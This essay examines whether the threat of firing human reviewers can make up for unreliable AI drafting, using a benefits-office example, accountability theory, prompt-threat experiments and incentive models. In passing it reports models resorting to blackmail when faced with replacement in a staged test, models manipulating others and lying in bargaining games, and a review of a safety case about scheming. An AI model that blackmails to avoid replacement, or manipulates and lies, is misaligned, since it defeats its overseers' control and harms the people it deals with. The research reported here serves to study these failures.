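# Can holding people accountable make up for unreliable AI? The "we can fire them" model of oversight

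## What is the "we can fire them" argument?

The "we can fire them" argument is the common claim that an unreliable artificial intelligence (AI) system is acceptable, or that human work is safer than a machine's, because an employer can punish or replace a person when something goes wrong. People use it mostly when an organisation has placed an employee between an AI system and the people affected by the result.

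A benefits office might use an AI system to draft letters telling applicants what they will receive, and have a clerk approve each letter before it goes out. Some drafts contain a wrong amount or cite a rule that does not apply. The manager knows this and has told the clerk that the clerk is responsible for any mistake in an approved letter. When a colleague asks whether the office should use the system at all, the manager replies that somebody signs every letter, and that he can fire anybody who signs carelessly. The clerk is the reviewer, the person who checks the output and signs off on it.

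The argument has no single author. It appears in company policies, management writing and online disputes among programmers, usually without any explicit mention of firing. In Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), George C. Lee of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute described the firm's human "checkers" for sensitive work, and Docusign's chief executive, Allan Thygesen, described checkpoints for human judgment. Neither mentioned what happens to a checker who misses something. The consultancy Oliver Wyman, in *Why Enterprises Need Human-First AI*, wants experts to "review, decide and remain responsible", and cites a line supposedly from a 1979 IBM training slide, which says that a computer can never be held accountable. Programmers tend to be more direct. ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026) concludes by elimination that responsibility falls on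 whoever shipped the code. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system that generates text and code, cannot be held responsible for a bug, its maker will say that it never meant anyone to use the model unsupervised, and the manager won't accept the blame either.

### Three versions of the argument

The manager's reply can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave another afloat.

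He most likely means the sign-off version, which holds that the system's errors are tolerable because a named person approves each output and could be fired for a bad one. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) makes a demanding form of this argument in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*. He tells his colleagues that accountability is "your job as the human in the loop" and that they should submit evidence that their code works along with the code. The benefits office asks only for a signature. As a claim about safety, the sign-off version is true only if the threat of firing reduces the number of wrong letters that go out. The relevant evidence is therefore how many AI errors reviewers catch when they try, whether they check better when they expect to justify themselves, and what they do after an employer has punished one of them.

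The comparison version of the argument is that the office would be safer if the clerk wrote the letters himself, rather than reviewing the software's, because he has something to lose and the software does not. Willison described this intuition in May 2026. When another team hands him a service for resizing images, he doesn't read every line of its code. He has started to treat AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) the same way, and this makes him uneasy, because people answer for what they do and a team can build a reputation. Andy Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, replies that social punishment is a clumsy way to improve behaviour, and that developers have far more freedom to monitor, reprogram or withdraw a machine than any employer has over a person. This dispute depends on the error rates of people and machines doing the same work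 and on what anyone can do to either after a failure, and has little to do with how well clerks proofread.

In the reversal version of the argument, the office can drop the AI software and put people back if the drafting goes badly. There is already some evidence of employers bringing people back. According to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*, the staffing firm Robert Half surveyed 2,000 hiring managers in the United States, and 32 per cent said that their organisation had cut a role or let someone go mainly because of AI or automation and had later rehired for that exact role. The Swedish payments company Klarna began recruiting customer-service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive conceded that its reliance on a chatbot had gone too far. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years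 after AI quality-control tools fell short. Ford's case fits less closely, because the company has not said that it had dismissed all of those engineers because of AI.

So reversals do happen, but the survey can't show what share of all firms reverse course or how much harm was done before they did. Among managers whose organisations had rehired, 40 per cent attributed this to institutional knowledge or context that the AI lacked, and 38 per cent to a greater need for oversight and quality control than they had expected. Dismissed staff take their institutional knowledge with them. In KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, Betsy Summers of the research firm Forrester adds that companies often miss the work people do outside their job descriptions. An office that has run without clerks for two years may be able to cancel the software in an afternoon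 but have nobody who remembers how the letters should read. The reversal version of the argument is probably strongest in the first months after the staff leave, and weaker after that.

### Accountability and reliability

The argument offers accountability in place of reliability, so it helps to define both. The usual starting point for accountability is *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, which defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office, and the actor can be a person or an organisation.

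Bovens includes possible consequences in his definition of accountability because without them the actor is only supplying information. The consequences don't have to occur. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because an ombudsman who cannot formally punish anyone may still secure redress, and partly because a forum may approve of what it hears.

By comparison, "we can fire them" seems to cover only a small part of accountability, since dismissal is one possible form of the last element in Bovens's list. A manager who sacks the clerk over a complaint, without asking how many letters he had that day or what information he could see, has skipped the explaining, the questioning and most of the judging. By Bovens's test, that is punishment with very little accountability. An organisation can also be an actor, so the office may still have to explain its conduct to an auditor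 or a court after the clerk has gone.

Reliability is how often a system gives a correct result under the conditions in which people use it. A drafting system that does well on tidy sample cases may do much worse on an applicant with two part-time jobs and a change of address. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical engineering to divide reliability into four parts: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes when conditions shift, whether it can detect when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. The paper also cautions that a more capable system is not automatically more reliable. The third part matters most to a reviewer, because the clerk would know where to look if the software marked the letters it was likely to have got wrong.

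Accountability and reliability can each exist without the other. Suppose a clerk approves 300 letters a day, which gives him about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour shift, and one draft in twenty is wrong. He catches ten of the day's fifteen bad letters. His manager asks him to explain the other five, judges him fairly and docks his pay. Every element of accountability is present, but five people still have the wrong letter. Now suppose the office buys a very reliable system that errs once in 100,000 letters and sends them without anyone's approval. When an applicant receives the one bad letter, there may be nobody at the office with a duty to explain it to her or the power to correct it.

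### How close the person stands to the decision

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can change, an AI system's output before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person has to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the consequential act, and to machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training. The phrase causes much confusion because it can describe these very different jobs.

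In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux (2026) sort the jobs by what happens if the person does nothing. In the benefits office as it stands, no letters go out while the clerk is at lunch. Baum and Laux call this kind of involvement a gate, and they reserve "in the loop" for it. A compulsory sign-off counts, however routine it has become. Suppose instead that each letter goes out after an hour unless the clerk stops it, even if he is at lunch. He is then a switch, and Baum and Laux would say that he is "on the loop", monitoring a process that runs without him and stepping in when he sees a reason to.

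An even looser arrangement would have him look at monthly totals, such as the number of complaints or the share of letters the office had to correct, and adjust the system for the next month. Baum and Laux treat this as a delayed form of being on the loop. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, classify it separately as "over the loop", which also includes setting the system's objectives. They also list how each arrangement tends to fail. Approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows, people monitoring a system become less vigilant, and a review of totals finds harm to any one person late. They advise combining the arrangements according to what is at stake. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its 2026 framework for AI agents, similarly asks organisations to require human approval for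 high-stakes or irreversible actions and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works.

The threat of dismissal suits some of these jobs better than others. When a clerk signs each letter, the manager knows whom to blame for a bad one. With a veto window, the manager would have to blame the clerk for failing to notice something, and someone who reads only monthly totals could hardly answer for a single wrong amount. That may be part of why sign-off is so popular with organisations that want a named person on record.

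Being in the loop does not by itself give a person power over the result. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and reasoning. It reports repeated warnings that substantive review decays into ceremonial review when reviewers have too much to read or the text is fluent enough, but notes that most independent tests of oversight have used simulated conditions. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. A clerk who may approve letters but needs a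 supervisor's permission to reject one would probably lack that authority.

### The two positions

Rod Trent argues in *Don't Blame the Bot* (2026) that people must remain accountable for what AI agents do. An agent cannot be taken to court or explain itself to a regulator, but people chose its goal, its tools, the data it could see and whether anyone had to approve irreversible steps. If an organisation may say "the bot did it", those people have no reason to choose better next time, and anyone harmed has nobody to turn to. Trent concludes that "Delegation does not transfer accountability. It concentrates it." Auditors already apply a similar principle. James Randall points out in *someone still has to sign it* that they look for one named person behind a software change and a different one behind its approval, and don't care whether a human or a model wrote it. In medical training, the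 neuroradiologist Benjamin Kwan argues in Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* that AI should never replace the human in decisions about trainees. On this view, responsible use starts with knowing who answers for the result, and a system nobody will answer for should not be running, however well it performs on average.

Critics argue that threatening to fire reviewers doesn't make them able to catch a system's mistakes. Pavel, who writes the newsletter Product Picnic, says executives order staff to use a tool that keeps giving wrong answers, then make them responsible for correcting it. He sums up the message in most workplaces as "Figure it out yourself, or you're fired." He once worked on a chat system that passed a conversation to a human operator whenever it was unsure what to do next, and the operator could find the problem by scrolling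 up a few messages. Language models, he says, give no such signal. Their mistakes can be anywhere, in text that reads as smoothly as the correct parts, and people are bad at finding them, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Threatening a clerk doesn't give him more time or show him the applicant's file. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers lack the practical capacity to judge independently, and proposes that organisations test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. Without those, critics say, the reviewer is a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system he barely controlled. They would rather identify what the system gets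 wrong and design the work around that.

Trent and Pavel agree more than their tone suggests. Trent says that a rubber stamp is not oversight, and that a reviewer needs time, context, competence and a real ability to say no. Pavel clearly wants the executives held responsible. Trent is mainly concerned with who is responsible after a wrong letter goes out, while Pavel is mainly concerned with whether anyone could have stopped it. The manager in the benefits office responds to Pavel's concern by saying who is responsible, which works only if the fear of dismissal makes the clerk better at finding the fifteen bad letters.

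## Can an AI system be held to account in any useful sense?

The line about accountability that Oliver Wyman cites comes from an image of a page in capital letters, which has become popular in arguments about AI. The page begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that management decisions must therefore never be left to one. Willison collects what little is known about its origin in *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025). A Twitter user posted the image in February 2017 and said it came from internal IBM training in 1979. Somebody had found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood later destroyed it. When Jonty Wareing asked IBM's corporate archives about the page, an archivist replied that he had searched several times and could not find it. Branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The page may well be genuine,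 but the evidence for it is an image and its owner's word.

Genuine or not, it gives no reason why its second sentence should follow from its first. The philosopher Trystan Goetze supplies one in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. If a bank refuses someone a loan, they can ask a human adviser for reasons, dispute them, and complain to a supervisor or regulator. A computer can take in only the kinds of information its designers allowed for, and blaming it achieves nothing. Goetze thinks this matters however accurate the system is.

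The manager of the benefits office is worried more narrowly about wrong letters. He thinks a clerk who can be fired will write fewer of them than software will.

### What dismissal does

Sacking a clerk who makes more mistakes than his colleagues stops the harm he was doing, shows the other clerks what the office won't tolerate, and gives the applicants he wronged some satisfaction. The threat of being sacked may also have made him more careful beforehand. An office can't sack a drafting system, but it can restrict the system to simpler letters or withdraw it, and the developer can retrain it on new examples.

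Removing a careless clerk helps if his carelessness is a fairly stable trait and his replacement is less careless. Software looks easier to replace, because the office can test a new model on a thousand old letters with known answers before it sends anything out, but the results may be a poor guide to how the model handles other work. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six language models by how often they manipulated others in five kinds of task. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative when selling a product. This is only a warning, because manipulation is a different failing from getting an amount wrong, but a model with a good record on housing letters could still be bad at disability letters.

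Sanctions work better on software than on people when the aim is to stop the harm. If the office withdraws the system, the bad letters stop the same afternoon at every desk, whereas a fired clerk can take his habits to another employer. However, the developer can still sell the same model to other offices. The office can also enforce a restriction more easily on software, because it can block the system from drafting letters to people with two jobs rather than trusting it to avoid them.

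Firing a clerk teaches the remaining clerks only if they notice that their colleague has gone, work out why, and change what they do. A developer can apply the same update to many copies of a model, but another company's model won't benefit unless engineers there hear about the failure and act on it.

Holding an AI system to account is least useful for satisfying the people it has wronged. An applicant who missed her rent because of a wrong letter gets nothing from hearing that the office has retrained the system. A reader replying to Masley's essay says this shouldn't matter, because revenge on something that isn't conscious is pointless and preventing deaths is worth far more than making a wrongdoer suffer. That seems right about revenge, but the applicant probably also wants the correct amount, a reason, and an admission that the office made a mistake. Goetze argues on the Blog of the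 APA that the people who built and deployed the system should explain its decisions, apologise for its errors and repair them, and replace the system if nobody can explain how it decides.

### Threatening the model

That leaves deterrence. A language model has no wages to lose, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it is in use, so a threat can affect it only as extra text in the prompt, the instructions it receives. Such text might still improve its work. Models train on vast amounts of human writing, in which people with a lot at stake may take more care, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has claimed that models tend to do better when people threaten them.

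In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, a report from Wharton Generative AI Labs, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 198 science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65 per cent, and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options. Each model answered each question 25 times under each of nine conditions. In one condition, the researchers added nothing to the question. In others, they threatened to punch the model or report it to HR, or promised it a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars. The condition closest to dismissal was a mock email saying that the model would have to be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in 100 out of 100 trials.

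Testing eight additions on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark. Five of the 40 were statistically significant on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions, and most of the effects were small. The shutdown email made both Gemini models much worse at engineering, because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained almost ten percentage points on the engineering questions from a prompt that said its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work and that a billion dollars was available for its mother's cancer treatment. The other four models showed no comparable improvement, and Meincke and colleagues treat the result as a quirk of that model.

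Two newer experiments tested threats on a different set of models. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) put 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects to four models ten times, with prefixes that ranged from flattery to threats of destruction. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) also used 570 questions, with an instruction to reason step by step and a threat to wipe the model's environment and terminate it permanently if it chose the wrong option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a neutral prompt and with a threat.

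| Model | Dobariya and Kumar | Kumar and Dobariya, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3, then 79.3 | 87.8, then 88.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4, then 71.2 | 86.4, then 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4, then 90.7 | 90.1, then 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9, then 64.2 | 88.3, then 87.0 |

For three of the four models, the effect of the threat changed direction between the experiments. A manager who started threatening Gemini 2.5 Flash because of the earlier results would have made it slightly worse in the later setting, and its answers about 18 per cent longer. Fear is also a doubtful explanation for the big drops. In the earlier experiment, extravagant flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by more than ten points, a bigger drop than the threat caused, so perhaps any strange preamble hurts performance. Every model's neutral score was higher in the experiment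 with step-by-step reasoning, by 17 points for Flash Lite. The prompts and settings differed in other ways too, so the reasoning instruction may not explain the whole gain, but no threat produced a gain close to that size.

Rudeness and emotional pressure don't seem to improve accuracy much either. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that very rude prompts rarely made GPT, Gemini or Llama models more accurate. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that adding emotional language to a prompt changed accuracy by less than 2 per cent. Most of the models tested are small or well behind the best of 2026, so a newer system could respond differently. An office that wanted to rely on threats would have to test them on its own model and letters.

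A model can also sound more motivated without doing better work. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models to rate their motivation for various tasks on a scale up to 100. Threats of punishment raised the ratings and made the models more likely to pick the threatened task over another. The effect on the quality of the work, as graded by another language model, was mixed and varied between models. Prompts calling the task meaningless or futile reliably made the work worse. One result slightly favours threats, since in four of the five models the prospect of losing money improved performance more than the prospect of earning it.

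Penalties had a clearer effect when Zaman and colleagues built them into a bargaining game. Two copies of a model divided 100 tokens according to how much each claimed to value them, and the game subtracted 0, 80 or 250 from the score of a model that misstated its valuation. Five of the six models lied less as the penalty rose, while the sixth, a Llama model, hardly changed. In another game, where the prompt mostly described the stakes in words, the incentive had about a third as much effect as whether the instructions encouraged honesty or selfishness. So a penalty can change what a model does when it is a number in the problem the model is solving and lying is one of the available moves. A drafting system that misapplies the rule on part-time wages isn't choosing to lie, and there is no such number in a benefits letter. Threats of replacement may even backfire. Fortune (2025) reported that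 leading models often resorted to blackmail in a staged test that left them little alternative except accepting replacement.

### Masley's argument and the replies to it

None of this would trouble Masley much, because he thinks developers have better tools than punishment. In his view, people who share the IBM slide use "accountable" to mean "socially punished". To compare these tools with punishment, he describes an employer who treats people the way developers treat software. When Martha keeps saying incorrect things about a topic, the employer performs neurosurgery on her to rewire the fault. When Andy runs over a squirrel, the employer reviews footage from the cameras that surround his car day and night, then operates on his brain before letting him drive again. Doing this to people would be monstrous, and Masley's point is that it would also work much better than telling them off.

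His real example is a cat that a Waymo driverless car ran over in San Francisco. He guesses that human drivers hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many leave before anyone can read the number plate. A Waymo has the company's name painted on it, and the company can change how its cars detect their surroundings. By contrast, a person who kills someone while driving drunk in Florida can eventually drive again if it was a first drink-driving offence.

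The ratio is a guess, but the comparison is fair. It seriously weakens the claim that human work must be safer because people can suffer consequences, because a cat's safety depends on how often cars hit cats. The replies to Masley are mostly about whether developers can and will use the power he describes.

One of them concerns explanations. Another reader, commenting on Masley's essay, points out that a driver's account of an accident may be partly reconstructed but still draws on thinking that took place, while an AI system asked the same question would generate a plausible story unconnected to its computation. "Unconnected" may be too strong, because the motivation scores that Nahum and colleagues collected did predict which tasks the models chose. But predicting a choice is not the same as explaining it, and the benefits office would be unwise to accept a model's own account of why it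 cut somebody's payment. The office can instead give the model the same case a hundred times, changing one fact at a time, to see which change alters the amount. This wouldn't work with a clerk, who would remember the case and know he was in trouble.

The same reader doubts that repairs will last. If engineers had written a car's decisions line by line, they could find the faulty line and be confident in the correction. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and there is usually no such line to find. In the prompt experiments, the threats and tips that Meincke and colleagues tried made little difference on average, but they raised accuracy on some individual questions by as much as 36 percentage points and lowered it on others by as much as 35. The researchers had no reliable way to predict which. A developer who retrains the drafting system on letters about part-time wages may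 therefore find that it handles those letters well but makes mistakes on a differently worded one, or on a rule that it used to get right. Retrained clerks also slip back into old mistakes, but a clerk who finally understands the rule will probably recognise that it applies when an applicant describes her job in an odd way, whereas the office would have to check that the software does.

The strongest objection to Masley is that somebody has to decide to make the repair. He says himself that Waymo has a strong incentive to fix its cars because even minor bad publicity could cost it a lot of money. The car can't be shamed, but it improves because people at the company don't want to lose business. Masley is therefore still relying on accountability, but of the firm rather than the car. This works well when the harm is visible and the company is easy to identify, as when a car with a logo on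 its door kills a cat in the street. But an applicant whose payment is slightly too low may never find out. The office may not count such errors, and if it rents the model from a developer with thousands of other customers, it can complain but can't retrain the model itself. The people who can rebuild the system may then have no particular reason to do so, unless the law makes their firm liable or a customer threatens to leave.

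### Copies of one model

Masley also imagines a company with 20 million representatives, each talking to a different member of the public. A few turn out to be giving terrible advice, so the company kills all 20 million and replaces them with better ones. The example shows how thoroughly a developer can correct its product, as he intends, but it also shows why an AI system is such an odd employee. The representatives are all copies of one model, so the company can't sack only the bad ones. A fault that appears in a few conversations is present in every copy and can surface whenever someone asks a similar question. Closing the program and opening it again doesn't help, because the manager gets the same model.

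A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind's case relied partly on a comparison between AI systems and human staff. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found this comparison weak because AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than employees, they may produce more than people can realistically review, and their failures are more likely to occur together.

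Failures that occur together can do a lot of harm even when the average error rate looks fine. Imagine that the benefits office has 20 clerks who each write 300 letters a day, and that a rule about part-time wages comes up in one letter in 50. That makes six such letters a day for each clerk and 120 for the office. Each clerk has a one in 20 chance of having misunderstood the rule, independently of the others. On average one clerk has it wrong, and the office sends

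20 × 1/20 × 6 = 6 wrong letters a day.

Now one model drafts all the letters, and it too has a one in 20 chance of misapplying the rule. The average is

1/20 × 120 = 6 wrong letters a day,

exactly as before. But the model will either get all of these letters right or get all 120 wrong. With the clerks, there is about a 36 per cent chance that nobody has misunderstood the rule, and practically none that all 20 have. The office with clerks is likely to have a small problem. The office with software will probably have no problem at all, and has a one in 20 chance of a very large one.

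Shared errors can be easier to notice and fix. A hundred and twenty applicants with the same complaint attract more attention than six, and one successful repair helps all of them, whereas the manager of the clerks would first have to find out which of the 20 had misread the rule. But the office loses the protection of a second opinion. A clerk who is unsure can ask a colleague, who probably doesn't share his misunderstanding, while asking the model again may just produce the same mistake. In the experiment by Dobariya and Kumar, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers in all ten runs while getting about 29 per cent of the neutrally worded questions wrong, so a majority vote across the runs would have corrected almost nothing. Other models vary more from one run to the next, and a vote might correct their occasional errors, though it won't help with a rule that the model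 usually gets wrong.

Replacing an AI model is also all-or-nothing. When the manager replaces one clerk, the other 19 carry on as before, and a bad successor affects only that clerk's letters. A new model changes how the office drafts all 6,000 letters on the day it arrives. It may get the 120 letters about part-time wages right but introduce a mistake about pensions that none of the clerks ever made. Ordinary software already carries this risk. Barrett and colleagues cite a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

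## How much can the threat of dismissal lower the error rate?

The clerk in the benefits office decides how carefully to check each letter, and the manager expects the threat of dismissal to make him more careful. How many wrong letters this prevents depends on several factors that are easier to separate in a simple model.

### The clerk's choice

Suppose the drafting system gets a share p of its letters wrong. The clerk puts effort e into checking each letter, meaning time and concentration, and catches a share d(e) of the errors, which is his detection rate. He also makes false overrides: he wrongly rejects or changes a share f of the correct letters. As shares of all letters,

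missed errors = p × (1 − d)

false overrides = (1 − p) × f.

Checking is tiring, so the clerk won't do an unlimited amount of it. Let q be the chance that the office traces a missed error to him, and L what the dismissal that follows would cost him in lost pay and reputation. Each letter then carries an expected loss for him of q × L × p × (1 − d). He will raise his effort until a little more of it would cost him as much as it saves:

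marginal cost of effort = q × L × p × d′(e),

where d′(e) is the additional share of errors he would catch with a little more effort.

The manager can change q by keeping better records and L by making the threat harsher. Neither changes p, because the software drafts the same letters whatever happens to the clerk. The threat can therefore work only by changing his effort. Firing him might bring in a better clerk, but that is a separate effect from the threat's. If a letter misstates an applicant's savings and the clerk can't see her bank statements, d′ is zero for that error and the threat has no effect on it.

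Time also limits d. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the checker finds the same proportion of the remaining errors in each minute of steady looking. Under this model, a clerk who catches ten of the fifteen errors in 300 letters during an eight-hour day would need about 3.6 times as long, or more than 28 hours, to catch 98 per cent of them. Real checking won't follow this curve exactly, but the last few errors are usually the hardest to find, and the threat of dismissal doesn't give the clerk more time to look for them.

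### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a system with an error rate of 5 per cent gets 500 of 10,000 letters wrong. A clerk who feels fairly safe in his job misses half of the errors (250) and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the 9,500 correct letters (95). When his manager threatens to fire him, he looks harder and becomes more suspicious. He now misses only 30 per cent of the errors (150) but overrides 3 per cent of the correct letters (285), so the total number of mistakes rises from 345 to 435.

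| Arrangement | Missed errors | False overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error rate, no checking | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 5% error rate, relaxed clerk | 250 | 95 | 345 |
| 5% error rate, threatened clerk | 150 | 285 | 435 |
| 1% error rate, relaxed clerk | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| 1% error rate, no checking | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Cutting the system's error rate to 1 per cent, while keeping the relaxed clerk, reduces mistakes far more than the threat of dismissal does. The clerk would then catch 50 errors and create 99, so the office would make fewer mistakes if he approved everything unread. Checking reduces the total only when he catches more errors than he creates, that is, when p × d is larger than (1 − p) × f. This condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves, because he has fewer errors to catch and more correct letters to spoil.

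The threat of dismissal can't bring missed errors down to very low levels. To get them down to 10 with the original system, the clerk would have to catch 98 per cent of the system's errors. The relaxed clerk, who catches half, could meet the same target only if the system's error rate fell to 0.2 per cent. The office may not be able to buy a system that good, or even one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, whereas the manager can threaten the clerk immediately without spending anything. The example therefore shows how much the clerk must improve to match a moderate improvement in the software, but not that improving the software is always the practical choice.

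The totals also assume that both kinds of error do equal harm, which is often wrong. An applicant who receives too little money may miss her rent, while one whose correct letter goes back for redrafting may only wait another day. The threat prevents 100 missed errors but adds 190 false overrides, so it reduces the total harm if a missed error does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a false override. If a missed error does ten times as much harm, and the harm of one false override counts as 1, the total falls from 2,595 with the relaxed clerk to 1,785 with the threatened one, a reduction of almost a third. The better system with the relaxed clerk would bring it down to 599. If an override holds up an urgent payment, and the typical missed error is a misspelt street name, the threat increases the total harm.

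Lijo recommends reporting a break-even figure of this kind because a wrong number in a board memo does more harm than a wrong colour on a slide. To calculate the figure, an office needs to know both how many errors its clerks catch and how many good letters they reject.

### Needless rejections and speed targets

The threat of dismissal gives a clerk good reason to override more, because he can lose his job for approving a bad letter but probably not for sending back a good one. He could even miss no errors at all by rejecting all 10,000 letters, but the office would then have to write every letter by hand and would get no benefit from the drafting software it paid for.

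The manager will probably respond by setting a target for letters approved per day. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure well. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality. Teachers paid according to test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. When workers must divide their attention among duties, a stronger incentive for one draws effort away from the others, and the best contract can be a fixed wage.

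In the benefits office, the manager can count letters every evening, but he learns about a missed error only if somebody complains. A daily target makes it harder for the clerk to spend another minute on a letter, which raises the left-hand side of the condition that determines his effort, while the threat of dismissal raises the right-hand side. The target may therefore discourage the care that the threat is meant to produce.

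Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by weakening the incentives for competing tasks. The office could halve the target to 150 letters a day, giving the clerk 3.2 minutes for each. Under Lijo's search model, his detection rate would rise from 67 to 89 per cent without any threat. But the office would need two clerks to handle the same number of letters, which may be why managers find threats more attractive.

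### Why better systems weaken the threat

The error rate p appears on the right-hand side of the clerk's condition. If the system makes fewer mistakes, any given letter is less likely to get him fired, so he has less reason to check it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) illustrates a very similar model with a reviewer whose detection rate equals his effort and whose disutility from effort is half the effort squared. For the clerk, this gives d = q × L × p. If q × L is 10, he catches half of the errors when p is 5 per cent.

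| System's error rate | Share the clerk catches | Missed errors in 10,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80% | 160 |
| 5% | 50% | 250 |
| 1% | 10% | 90 |

Here, when the system's error rate falls from 8 to 5 per cent, the letters get worse because the clerk's checking declines faster than the software improves. When the rate falls to 1 per cent, the letters end up better than they were at 8 per cent, even though the clerk has almost stopped checking. The worked example was therefore optimistic in assuming that he would still catch half the errors after the system improved.

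How much the threat of dismissal lowers the error rate depends on how quickly checking finds errors. In Lijo's search model, a worker who knows the true error rate and weighs his time against the consequences of errors lets through drafts with a constant error rate. Suppose that an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to sort out if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the system is wrong more than 0.85 per cent of the time. Above that threshold, 0.85 per cent of drafts go out with an error, whether the system's own error rate is 2 per cent or 20. A better system saves the worker time, but it doesn't improve quality until it is good enough for him to stop checking altogether. Lijo calculates that an office would need 352 audited drafts in a row without an error to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the system is that good.

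Other economists have reached similar conclusions in different ways. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which tests its model on professional recruiters, argues that people working with a very good algorithm can get worse results than people working with a poorer one, because they stop paying attention. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that improving the underlying technology can backfire by ending supervision that was still worthwhile. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. They argue that a firm might sensibly choose a less reliable system because it keeps staff alert, but that a system with predictable weaknesses would be better still, since staff would know when to check it.

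To keep the clerk's effort constant while p falls from 5 to 1 per cent, the manager would have to make q × L five times as large. Yin and colleagues prove a general version of this for pay. If a reviewer's pay rises in proportion to the accuracy of the finished work, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Under more elaborate formulas that depend only on accuracy, the necessary payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer, though perhaps more slowly. These formulas include a wage that stops when somebody finds an error.

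Their solution is for the employer to plant errors in a small share of the AI outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one he corrects. The incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the system makes. The benefits office could put a wrong amount in one letter in 50. It would always know whether the clerk had missed a planted error, and it could measure his detection rate. But the planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, or he will learn to find only the planted ones. The office must also stop the ones he misses before they reach an applicant.

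The p in the clerk's condition is the error rate he believes in. Someone with the same q × L of 10 who thinks the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 5, will miss 450 of 500 errors. Lijo tested the effect of false beliefs on AI reviewers rather than people, giving them explicit costs for checking and for missing an error in briefs drawn from company filings. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

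Whether users judge an AI system's accuracy correctly matters to the case for the threat of dismissal. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a user who relies on an AI system's prediction and may harm somebody else. If she judges the system's accuracy correctly and can pay for the harm, making her fully liable is the best rule. It gives her the right incentive to think for herself and makes her willing to pay for a more accurate system, which gives the manufacturer a reason to build one. If she overestimates the accuracy, she thinks too little and the manufacturer can exploit her mistake. Moving some of the liability to the manufacturer may then be better. The benefits office could also tell its clerks how often the drafts are wrong, which would cost much less than sacking them.

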